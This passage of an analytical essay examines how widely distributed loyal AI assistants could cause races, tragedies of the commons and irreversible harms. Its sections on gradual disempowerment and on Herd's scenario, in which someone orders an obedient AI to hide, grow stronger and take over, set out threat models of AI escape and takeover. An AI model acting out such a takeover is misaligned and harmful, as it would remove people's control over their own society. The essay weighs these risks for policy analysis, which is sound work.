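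The figure is limited evidence about races because Anthropic kept doing other research during the delay. It mainly shows that pausing one stage of training achieves little, and only partly that one company can achieve little alone. Rules covering more companies would achieve only slightly more. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, so their result isn't an independent check. They explain that the delay is short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly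 behind the new one.

Lifland believes that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that a plan from his organisation would delay superintelligence until 2040 while spreading power across more companies and countries. In the race model, spreading power would usually add to the danger. The plan therefore also relies on slowing research, so that the additional companies and countries don't join the race.

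### Losing control while every assistant obeys

Whether to slow down is mainly up to the people who build AI, but everyone who uses it has to decide how much to delegate. In 2025 Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors described *gradual disempowerment*, in which people lose control of their society without any AI seizing it. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because they needed people's participation. Firms need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and those people can strike, rebel or refuse to cooperate. As AI takes over the work, institutions have less reason to look after people, and leaders who insist on keeping people involved lose ground to leaders who don't. Co-author David Duvenaud, who explained the argument in an interview with Wiblin, believes people could lose control in this way even if every AI faithfully followed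 its operator's goals.

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, imagines how this might happen in business. Companies buy software that helps managers make decisions, and it soon does most of the managing itself. Companies that automate less fall behind. The automated ones start trading mostly with one another, replace their remaining workers on generous terms, and sell people plenty of cheap goods. Regulators struggle to follow what the companies are doing and can't easily show that customers have been harmed. By the time people are sure something has gone wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies gradually use up the farmland and water that people need to survive.

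Critch then changes the story so that software replaces engineers before managers, or so that banks and governments try harder to keep up, but it ends the same way. He compares this to a group of people who keep walking to a restaurant even if one wanders off or someone else takes the lead. Reforming a single company wouldn't help much, because its competitors would take over its role. In the version with more active governments, countries with looser rules attract the automated companies, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence.

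The companies' software in the story pursues goals that nobody fully understands, so the story is not a clean test of loyal AI. When readers objected to this, Critch described a company whose automated chief executive is closely aligned with its board. The executive meets the board regularly to check what it wants, but the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to skip them. The executive warns that its decisions will then follow the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would like the others to bring the meetings back, but a board that did so alone would fall behind.

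Having a person involved isn't enough to keep people in charge, as Critch shows with an example of two countries that prepare to retaliate automatically against any attack. One country's warning system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In a second version, people monitor the warnings, but the war still happens because their orders are to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. A person monitoring the warnings preserves the option of peace only if he has the time and authority to question them.

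How much control people lose also depends on whether keeping it has a one-time or a yearly cost. Suppose two equally rich firms each grow by 10% a year. If the owners of one firm make a single payment of 5% of its wealth for a good system to supervise their AI, it will always have about 49% of the firms' combined wealth. If supervision instead slows its growth from 10% to 9% a year, its share falls to 39% after fifty years and 29% after a hundred.

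Some critics of the disempowerment argument expect the cost to be closer to the one-off kind. They argue that owners could let a loyal AI run the business at full speed and themselves decide only what to do with the profits. This is a good reply for people who own a business, but someone who lives on wages has no profits to direct. If AI takes over his job, he could be left with a perfectly loyal assistant and very little money to run it. Humans would still control the economy in that case, but most people would have no part in that control.

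### Whether the assistants would warn their users

A loyal assistant that could foresee its user losing power would presumably warn them. Shareholders could ask whether a new way of running their company would leave them powerless, and vote against it if so. This wouldn't require anyone to care about society as a whole, since people with power usually want to keep it. The objection is serious, especially if the main danger is that people don't notice what they are giving away.

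Responding in a discussion of Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), one of the paper's authors argued that even if everyone had a fully loyal AI representative, the representatives might not be able to solve people's collective problems. In his example, several small states in an arms race each have an AI diplomat. The diplomats might stop the race. But the more sophisticated ones might instead compete to be the first to commit to threats, and the weaker ones might refuse a complicated power-sharing deal because they feared it would eventually leave them with no power. He said he wasn't certain, and that the question for him was whether collective problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

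He also compared people to monkeys whose human advocates sincerely represent them. The advocates see that developers want the monkeys' forest, but they spend some of their time on the monkeys, so they earn less than humans who work only for themselves, and they slowly lose influence. Even monkeys with investments eventually have to sell. The advocates are loyal and well informed but too weak to win.

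Warnings help most when people would act differently if they knew more. The translator probably already knows that sending work she hasn't read is risky, and a warning from her assistant won't bring back her clients. The employees who signed the July statement understood the race they were in, but their companies kept racing. Still, understanding the problem led the employees to ask for a joint solution, which is a necessary step towards getting one.

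*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more hopeful. It argues that people can study a slow loss of control as it happens and use AI to help them respond, whereas they may recognise a sudden seizure of power only when it is too late. This is an advantage if people act while the loss is still easy to reverse. In one version of Critch's story, people ask their governments to shut the automated companies down, but by then the governments could do it only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

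### From a few labs to millions of users

The race model and the 2026 evidence concern a handful of organisations competing for an enormous prize. A million users aren't all competing to be the one winner, so the almost certain disaster that the model's formula would predict for a million competitors doesn't apply to them. Thousands of translators can make a living at the same time, and a retired person who lets others get ahead with AI may lose nothing.

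Another difference is that one team's recklessness in the model ruins everyone, while a user who lets an assistant book a holiday unchecked mostly risks his own holiday, so he has good reason to check. The evidence from the labs applies best where people compete for a limited number of places and others suffer much of the harm from their haste. This is often true of political campaigns and companies bidding for contracts. The evidence applies much less to everyday uses such as learning a language or planning meals.

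Where it does apply, more participants make a joint solution harder. The leaders of a few labs could meet and check one another's data centres. Mowshowitz argues that if people can't coordinate to pause AI development, they have little hope of coordinating to limit the use of AI, because individuals, firms and nations all have reasons to use it. The translators would have to reach an agreement with everyone who could do their work, including people who have never translated anything but now have an assistant that can.

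### Races that reward safety

Competition has advantages that a race model leaves out. Several teams try more ideas than one, and a mistake that would affect every user of a single developer's product may affect only one of several rival products. Zuckerberg expects billions of people with capable agents to invent things that established institutions would miss. If he is right that people won't adopt agents they can't trust, competition should also reward the more trustworthy provider. Critch agrees that competitive processes aren't always bad. He cites Hunt (2020), who found historical precedents for races to the top and to the middle, and he supports a proposal to have people compete to develop better regulation.

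Safety wins customers when they can recognise it and would themselves suffer without it. A client who has lost a lawsuit over a mistranslated contract may be happy to wait an hour for a careful translator. In terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, careful work is then part of a team's capability, and skipping it no longer helps the team win.

When customers can't reward safety, competitors may want a rule that restrains them all. Ice hockey players played without helmets for decades, partly because they thought wearing one would put them at a disadvantage. The National Hockey League required new players to wear helmets starting in 1979, and the rule lasted, in part because referees can easily see whether a player is wearing one.

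AI companies are looking for something equally easy to check. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits that developers would commit not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The limits would be based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which usually falls as models become more capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, but prefer other ways of slowing development, partly because a company could manipulate the measure. A standard for translators would be even harder to enforce, because nobody can see whether a translator has read a draft. Clients could instead ask a translator to sign each translation and accept liability for any mistakes, which would give her a reason to start reading drafts again.

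## Shared resources that many assistants draw on at once

People can harm one another without trying to outdo anyone when they all draw on something that no one owns. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) imagined a pasture open to every herder. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the profit from it, but all the herders share the loss of grass. Each therefore keeps adding animals until together they ruin the pasture.

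### Ten boats

Suppose ten boats share a stock of 100 units of fish, and whatever they leave in the water grows by a fifth before the next year. With their old equipment, each boat can catch 1.6 units a year. Together they take 16 and leave 84, which grows back to just over 100, so they can keep fishing indefinitely.

Then every crew gets a loyal assistant that is good at finding shoals, and each boat can catch 4 units a year. The crews take 40 in the first year, and the remaining 60 grow to 72. They take 40 again in the second year, and the remaining 32 grow to 38. In the third year they take all 38, and the fishery is gone. Each crew has caught just under 12 units in all. At the old rate, each crew would have passed that total in the eighth year, and the fishery would still exist.

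An assistant that foresaw all this could still recommend the larger catch. If one boat takes 4 while the others stay at 1.6, it gains 2.4 immediately. This lowers next year's stock by 2.9, but ten boats split the loss, so that boat's share is about 0.3. If only one boat does this, the fishery survives until the thirteenth year, and in the first twelve years that boat catches as much as it would have caught in thirty at the old rate. If the other nine boats are already taking 4, a crew that holds back only gives everyone a poor fourth year of fishing.

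The new tools gave each crew more options, but with every crew using them, the catch grew until there was no fishery left, which no crew wanted. The old equipment had kept the catch down without anyone having to agree on a limit.

The crews can undo the damage for a while. If they stop fishing after one year, the stock is back above 100 in two years. If they stop after two, recovery takes six. Not every crew has to cut back. The stock can bear a total catch of about 16.7 a year, so nine boats could make room for one that takes 4 by cutting their own catch from 1.6 to 1.4 each. But once five boats take 4 each, the fishery will eventually collapse even if the other five don't fish at all.

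### Rules that users make for themselves

Hardin thought people could escape the problem by dividing the resource into private property or by agreeing to coerce one another. Many communities have managed shared resources with less outside help than he suggested they would need. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for her work, collected cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990). According to the encyclopedia article *Tragedy of the commons*, her examples include local communities that succeeded without regulation from above.

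One of Ostrom's cases was the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey. The fishers there listed the good fishing spots, drew lots for them each September and then moved along by one spot a day, so every crew got a turn at the best ones. Enforcement took little effort because a crew that took somebody else's spot would meet the crew whose turn it was. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to have a clear list of who could use the resource, rules that the users had helped to write, and a way for users to see what the others were taking.

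Loyal assistants could help with some of this by counting every boat's catch, which would make cheating hard to hide, and they might even negotiate a new limit for their users. But they could also upset rules that already work. A village that allowed only ten boats would have protected its fish when each boat caught 1.6, for a total of 16, but the same rule allows a catch of 40 once each boat can take 4. People can write a better rule, but many of the arrangements Ostrom studied had developed over generations, and the crews in the example have about two years to develop theirs.

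### Effort as a hidden limit

The fishery is a case of *depletion*, in which people use up a stock and may be unable to restore it. Shared use can also cause *congestion*, in which too many people want the same limited capacity at once, as on the autobahn. The capacity recovers when some of them leave. If many people follow similar advice, it may instead lead to growing *sameness*, in which a society tries fewer different things.

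Most of the evidence on AI so far concerns congestion. Recruiters, judges and reviewers can only read so much, and the effort of writing used to limit how much people sent them, just as poor equipment once limited how many fish people caught.

Suppose 100 people want 10 similar jobs. If each sends three applications, each employer reads 30, and each applicant has about a 10% chance of a job. If AI makes applications so easy to write that everyone sends six, each employer reads 60, but each applicant's chance is still about 10% because there are still only 10 jobs. Nobody can sensibly go back to three, because anyone who did so alone would have about half the chance of the others.

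Something similar seems to have happened on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers bid for them with a price and a short written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied the site's market for coding jobs. An average post drew about 29 applications before language models came into wide use and about 63 afterwards, and an application's chance of winning the job fell by more than half.

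The employers had more to read, and it was less useful. Before AI, a proposal tailored to the job was a sign of a good worker, because better workers had more reason to make the effort. Such a proposal could improve a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. After AI arrived, the quality of a proposal no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job successfully. Galdin and Silbert estimate from a simulation that if proposals carried no information, employers would hire workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. They put the combined loss to workers and employers at only about 1%, so most of the effect is on who gets the work.

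*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examined a tool on the same platform that wrote cover letters at a click. After its launch, the correlation between how closely a letter fitted the job and whether the employer replied fell by 52%. Employers gave more weight to workers' records on the platform instead, and the study found no change in overall hiring or wages during the months it covered. The shift probably still hurt newcomers, who have no record and could once have attracted attention with a careful letter.

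That loss looks more like depletion than congestion. Freelancer.com already limits how many bids a worker can make, from 6 a month for free members to 100 on one of its paid plans. A stricter limit would give employers fewer letters to read, but it would not make a polished letter a reliable sign of ability again.

### Courts and conferences

In Zuckerberg's thought experiment, everyone has a superintelligent lawyer. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, studies what has happened in American federal courts since people without lawyers gained access to chatbots that can draft a complaint. He examined about 2.8 million civil cases filed between 2008 and 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. People without lawyers brought 11.3% of these cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.9% after it. The number they brought each quarter rose by 55%, from 4,152 to 6,423.

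Total filings rose by only 2.9%, however, so AI has not flooded these courts. Their work may still have become harder, because somebody has to find out what each self-represented plaintiff is claiming. In two large case categories, Cohen-Sasson also compared freely drafted complaints that showed stylistic signs of AI with others from the same period. The AI-like complaints cited more law, but courts dismissed 61% of them, against 54% of the rest, and the plaintiffs who filed them won no more often. The study can't rule out that people with weak cases are simply more likely to use AI.

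First-time plaintiffs filed 79% of the AI-like complaints and 70% of the others. Some may have had a good claim but no earlier way to bring it. Even if most lose, they have gained an individual option, the chance to be heard, and a court that made filing difficult again would take it away.

Submissions to some academic conferences have risen sharply. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. In early November 2026, it listed 1,665 for its 2027 meeting. For a committee of 99 people, that means about 17 papers per member instead of 8. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them or knowing why anyone cares about them. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, also rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

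STOC responded with several rules, which it calls experiments. Each author may submit at most five papers. The papers are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining it. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a real author must appear and give the talk, and a paper without a video counts as withdrawn, so the final number of submissions may be below 1,665. Reviewers needn't watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk.

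The video restores some of the effort that AI removed. Someone who produces a paper with a prompt still has to learn enough to talk about it for twenty minutes. The cap is weaker because it limits how many papers each author can submit but not the number of authors, and submissions roughly doubled despite it. The rules also mean that STOC has given up anonymous review, which gives unknown researchers some protection against reviewers who favour famous names.

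Readers can have assistants too. One of STOC's reasons for making submissions public is that reviewers can then use AI on them without breaking confidentiality. If AI did all the reading well, human attention would be less of a limit, but the queue may then form at the next stage that AI can't speed up.

Scientists report something of this kind. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 of them, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. As Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 25% said theirs had shrunk. The scientists came from online panels, which may overrepresent keen AI users.

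A biologist who can test five ideas a year is probably better off choosing them from a backlog of fifty than from a list of five. A backlog becomes a problem when many groups depend on the same laboratory or instrument, because each group can now fill the queue with proposals with almost no effort.

### Whether assistants make people more alike

In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories and let some of them get ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, and the less creative writers gained most. But the stories written with AI ideas were also more alike than those written without them. Each writer had good reason to take the help, even though it left readers with less variety.

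The largest study, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Nature, 2026), concerns science. Hao, Xu and colleagues searched 41.3 million papers published from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences for research that used AI as a tool. They found about 311,000 such papers, or 0.75% of the total. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

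To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues had a language model assign each paper a position in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Samples of papers that used AI had a median spread 4.63% smaller than samples of papers that didn't, and the difference appeared in all six sciences. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. AI research was concentrated where data were plentiful, which suggests that many scientists were working on the same popular problems without paying much attention to each other.

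The 4.63% figure compares papers that used AI with papers that didn't, so it doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed by that much. However closely AI papers cluster, they narrow science only if they draw researchers away from other work, and at 0.75% of all papers they probably haven't drawn many away yet. Most of them also used older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers, rather than conversational assistants. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Their evidence is stronger on incentives, because a young scientist who saw those career figures would be tempted to use AI regardless of its effect on the range of topics.

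Newer evidence suggests how assistants could have this effect. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that scientists looking for a new direction often ask ChatGPT what to investigate. An Anthropic analysis of 207,049 research sessions, summarised in Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), found that scientists use AI most where it already performs well, not on the problems they consider hardest. The scientists Codreanu and colleagues surveyed also reported a tilt towards safer questions.

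But AI can also open up neglected areas of research. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, supplied structures for many proteins that nobody had mapped. Hill and Stein (2026) found in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that basic research on these proteins then rose by 15 to 40% relative to proteins whose structures were already known. This fits Hao and colleagues' point about data, since researchers moved to where AI had just supplied it. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) also links AI use in research to greater novelty, though how much greater depends on how scientists use it. Novel papers can still resemble one another, as the more creative stories did.

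Ahn (2026), in *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC*, expects personal AIs to add variety because each would learn from its own user, whereas a single central system would give millions of people the same view of the world. If every investment firm relied on one model, he argues, its blind spots could hurt all of them at once. This is a good reason to prefer many different models to one, but Ahn gives no data on whether personal assistants differ enough to avoid this. He also expects their core abilities to come from central training. Two assistants built on the same model may know different things about their users and still make the same mistakes.

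*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) studied applicants assessed by software from one vendor, pymetrics, and found that some were rejected everywhere they applied. It estimates that applicants would need to try at least 25 different positions to be reasonably sure of one recommendation to a human recruiter. If they all did so, uniform screening would add to the congestion in hiring.

Loyal advice could lead everyone to the same choice even if it contained no mistakes. Suppose that ten laboratories are looking for a cure and there are ten possible approaches. One has a 20% chance of working, and each of the others has a 10% chance. If every laboratory asks its assistant which approach is most likely to work and follows the advice, all ten try the same one, and the chance that anyone finds a cure is 20%. If each tried a different approach, the chance would be 69%.

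But an assistant that knew what the other laboratories were doing would give better advice. Ten laboratories on the best approach share a 20% chance of success, so each can expect only a tenth of the credit. A laboratory that moved to an untried approach would have a 10% chance of taking all the credit for a cure. If every assistant reasoned like this, no more than two laboratories would stay on the best approach, and the chance of a cure would be at least 66%. Self-interest would then spread the laboratories out almost completely. It fails to do so when assistants don't know what others are planning, or when people gain more by joining a crowd than by leaving it. The citations that AI papers attract suggest that scientists often gain more by joining.

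### Where a limit is worth having

Depletion is the strongest reason for a binding rule. The rule has to come early, because crews that wait for proof that the fish are disappearing may not get it until the third year. But it can limit the catch without restricting the assistants. If the ten crews agree to take no more than 16 units in total, each can still use its assistant to catch its share in fewer days and spend less on fuel.

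Congestion leaves more room for trial and error. If STOC's cap works badly, the committee can drop it next year and try something else. But people who lose out in the meantime, such as a student whose good paper nobody had time to read before she applied for jobs, may not get another chance. The choice of rule also determines who loses out. A fee for each job application would discourage poor applicants more than careless ones, while a limit on the number of applications would treat them alike. If an institution does nothing, good reviewers and serious authors may leave, and bringing them back is harder than shortening a queue.

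The evidence on sameness doesn't yet justify restricting what people ask their assistants, and it is hard to see how anyone could enforce such a restriction. Funders could instead reserve money for neglected questions or pay for data where there are none, as AlphaFold's effect on protein research suggests. Researchers can usually return to a neglected subject later, but only while there are people who know how to work on it. In the papers that Hao and colleagues examined, teams that used AI had an average of two junior scientists, compared with nearly three on other teams. If that means fewer people are learning a field's methods, some subjects could become much harder to return to once their last specialists retire.

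## Irreversible acts by a single user

The meadow was more fragile than the fishery because any one of its hundred owners could destroy it in an afternoon. Emptying the fishery took all ten crews, and each could see the stock shrinking. Some options that belong to the whole world are as fragile as the meadow. For example, a population that has never met a certain disease stays free of it only while everyone able to release it refrains, so restraint by nearly everyone is not enough.

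### A billion users and one attempt a year

Suppose that *N* people have assistants good enough to help with some irreversible harm. Each person has a chance *p* of attempting it in a given year, and each attempt succeeds with chance *s*. One person then causes the harm with chance *ps*. If they all act independently, the chance that it happens is

1 − (1 − *ps*)ᴺ.

With a billion users, each with a one-in-a-billion chance (*p*) of making an attempt in a given year, there is one attempt a year on average. If every attempt succeeds, the chance of disaster that year is 63%. If one in a hundred succeeds, the chance is about 1% a year and 39% over fifty years.

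A purely loyal assistant takes its goals from its user, so it does little to lower *p*. It also raises *s* by supplying skill and patience that the user lacks. Firm limits set by the provider would help, unless the user can switch to an assistant without them.

The formula assumes that each attempt's chance of success is independent of the others, which can be badly misleading. Suppose a thousand people try each year and *s* is 1%. If their chances are independent, somebody will almost certainly succeed. But the 1% may instead be the probability that the method works at all, in which case the risk stays at 1% however many people try.

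The formula also holds *p* and *s* fixed, though both can change. A widely reported attempt may raise *p* by inspiring others, while a good chance of getting caught lowers it by deterring most people. The value of *s* depends on other users, because the same assistants that help a few people attempt harm help many others detect and resist it. Much of the disagreement about wide distribution is about how it would affect *s*.

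### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from household materials. Real bombs need several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, which Bostrom thinks was luck.

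Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, the police can't reliably stop individuals in advance, states can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

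Some of Bostrom's black balls tempt powerful states to strike first, or lead millions of people to do a little damage each. Others let an individual or a small group do the damage, and the danger then depends on how much effort the damage takes and how severe it is. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a disease that could kill billions, he expects civilisation would probably fall within a few years. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on AI, but a capable assistant might replace four of the five people and most of the skill.

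Bostrom calls the people who would destroy civilisation even if it did them great harm the "apocalyptic residual", and finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million. A billion users would then include over a thousand of them. In the formula, changing the minds of half of them halves *p*, which cuts a 63% risk to 39%, or a 1% risk to 0.5%. But Bostrom thinks the total risk would fall by only a tenth or a twentieth, because nobody knows in advance how destructive the technology would be. If one willing person is enough to destroy civilisation, having five hundred instead of a thousand makes little difference.

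His general remedy for this danger is surveillance thorough enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack. He describes a world where everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and thinks this could soon cost less than 1% of world output. He acknowledges very serious downsides but leaves them for others to discuss.

Bostrom considers his hypothesis an open question, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis doesn't specify a date or a technology, so it can't show that any particular assistant is too dangerous to distribute. But it is a reason to doubt a promise that wide distribution will stay safe whatever people invent.

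### Mistakes by people who mean well

In 1859 Thomas Austin brought one or two dozen rabbits to Australia, which had almost no wild ones. He thought a few could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have imported rabbits and hadn't, but one person who thought it was a good idea was enough to cause the damage.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this should happen often. When many people can each take a step that affects everyone, whoever is most optimistic about the step in effect decides for everyone, even if they all want the common good.

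In this model, each person estimates the value of the step and takes it if the estimate is positive. The estimates are right on average but contain random errors. Suppose the true value is −1, so nobody should act, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. One person acts by mistake 16% of the time. If four people can each act alone, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, and with twenty it is 97%. The arithmetic is the same as for malicious users, but honest misjudgement is far more common than a wish to end civilisation.

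Better advice would reduce the errors. If assistants made them half as large, the risk with twenty people would fall from 97% to 37%. But if the same assistants also enabled two hundred people to take the step, the risk would be 99%. Assistants built on one model might also share their errors. Their users would then disagree less often, but fewer of them would notice a mistake.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share what they know, hold a vote, or allow for the likelihood that they are the most optimistic person in the group. Voting works well if errors are independent. In the example above, at least one of five people acts alone 58% of the time, while a majority approves acting only 3% of the time. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until scientists at a conference the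 following February agreed on guidelines. The microbiologists belonged to a small profession whose members could find one another, but a billion users of AI assistants could not do the same.

The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that history is full of people who rightly ignored the majority, such as Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. It argues that people already face strong pressure to conform and that the dangers of sharing weapons technology are widely understood. Bostrom and colleagues concede that acting alone may historically have done more good than harm overall, perhaps because past societies were too deferential.

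The objection is convincing for most requests to an assistant, but less convincing for acts that nobody can undo. Doctors could have stopped washing their hands if Semmelweis had been wrong, but Australia could not remove its introduced rabbits once they had spread.

### A contest between obedient AIs

Seth Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), argues that obedient AI could lead to disaster if enough people had it. His argument has four steps:

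1. The first AI systems with general human-level ability will probably follow orders, partly because the people who build them will want to stay in charge.
2. Those people could prevent others from building more only by some drastic act, which would be risky or bloody.
3. If they don't, such systems spread, and each can improve itself. Sooner or later someone orders one to hide, grow stronger and take over.
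4. Whoever attacks first probably wins, so the most ruthless users have the advantage. The result could be extinction or a permanent dystopia.

Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma that people play only once, with more and more players. The comparison isn't exact, because most people would rather live in peace than win a war, and they would gain by attacking only if they expected someone else to attack. But adding players makes that expectation more reasonable. Suppose each player is 1% likely to attack. With nine players, each faces about an 8% chance that at least one of the other eight will attack. With seventy, the chance is just over 50%, and peaceful players might strike first out of fear.

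Herd said from the start that he knew of good arguments that this outcome wasn't inevitable. After discussing it with readers, he accepted that humanity could survive for a while if a few governments controlled a handful of such systems, as it has with nine nuclear powers, but he did not think this could last indefinitely without better ways of coordinating than anyone had suggested to him. He also came to expect that the first groups to control such AI would try to stop it spreading, and hoped they would do so through a joint moratorium and share the benefits. His remaining hope is therefore mostly that such AI won't be widely distributed.

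The weakest point is the claim that the first attacker wins. Herd quotes the writer Eli Tyre, who says the claim holds only if conflict favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and if someone can develop the winning weapon cheaply or in secret. Waiting becomes much safer if defenders can survive a first strike, or if preparing one takes a huge and visible effort.

### Keeping defence ahead

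Zuckerberg's essay for Meta relies on defenders having more computing power than attackers, which lets defenders get more intelligence out of the same models. How much this helps depends on how close defenders come to fixing every flaw. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, defenders fix 95, and attackers have a one in five chance of finding each of the remaining five. The attackers then have a 67% chance of finding at least one. If defenders fix 99, that chance falls to 20%. These figures may be too pessimistic, since attackers would probably also struggle to find flaws that defenders missed with more computing power.

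Second, he argues that open tools make systems more secure. When many people can inspect software, more people find its weaknesses, and owners of small systems can fix their own. He fears that restricting these abilities would leave small systems vulnerable to attack. In the long run, he expects AI to make most of the world's code verifiably secure.

Buterin would give defence priority from the start. His philosophy, d/acc, is to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves without giving more power to a central authority. In *d/acc* (2025), he warns that spreading power without attending to defence leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone posing as a protector and taking permanent control. But he distrusts central defenders because they make mistakes too, and complains that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne.

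Bostrom likewise wants protective technologies to arrive before the destructive ones they guard against. He adds that if the destructive ones still have the advantage once both kinds are mature, this order only delays the danger.

The criticism Buterin found most compelling is that very powerful AI may arrive within a few years, before people can build all these defences, in which case they would also have to slow down the dangerous technology. In response, he proposes making users legally liable where possible, and perhaps also the owners of equipment that an AI takes over to cause harm. Liability would encourage companies to secure their equipment, but it wouldn't deter a user who doesn't expect to survive.

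If liability proved too weak, Buterin would support the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips could require weekly approval from three international bodies. The bodies could only stop all the chips or none, so they couldn't favour one company. Home computers would be exempt. Buterin would accept this limited central control to gain time for defence.

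### What has happened to software so far

The clearest evidence so far that AI helps defenders comes from a model that only some organisations could use. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of large American organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares them with Chinese technology firms that couldn't get the model. Relative to the Chinese firms, the firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

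Publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it, but there was no sign that they used the extra flaws. Both before and after the launch, the firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. These counts rule out a doubling of attacks but are too small to rule out a moderate change. Mosk observed when companies issued fixes, but not whether their customers installed them.

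Attackers did not have the model, so this is good evidence for giving it to defenders first. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if everyone got the model at once, as in Zuckerberg's thought experiment about hacking.

Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, come closer to that situation by giving the same AI systems both jobs. In five software environments whose flaws were not public, average scores were higher for repair in two and for attack in three. They also tested three systems on 209 flaws that were already public:

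| AI system | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

GPT-5.5 succeeded at 40 more attacks than GPT-5.3-Codex but at only three more repairs. If this pattern is general, better models would help attackers more than defenders, but one pair of models can't establish that. In 92 of 524 tests where the original attack no longer worked after a full or partial repair, another attack did. Since the AI systems worked alone, the experiment doesn't show how much they would help a human attacker or defender.

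The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert assessment for American policymakers, expects AI to favour attackers in the near term and perhaps defenders later. AI can help attackers find weaknesses and write deceptive messages faster. Defenders' work is harder to speed up because they have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and change systems without breaking them. The National Academies also doubt that limits on access to models can hold for long, because the technology spreads in many ways.

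*AI Security 2026* (2026), based on the security company Sophos' casework, finds that AI has made both attackers and defenders faster at familiar operations, with limited evidence of entirely new kinds of attack. A more hopeful article in Lawfare argues that AI on both sides may calm conflict between states by making attacks harder, although a state with fewer chances to attack might gamble on one dramatic strike.

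Even if defenders had an advantage on average, they would not all be equally protected. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points to poorly funded organisations with old systems, which face stronger attackers but can't use AI defences. Giving everyone a loyal assistant would provide these organisations with expert help, which supports Zuckerberg's argument. But a hospital that knows about a flaw may still be unable to fix it without replacing a machine it can't afford to replace.

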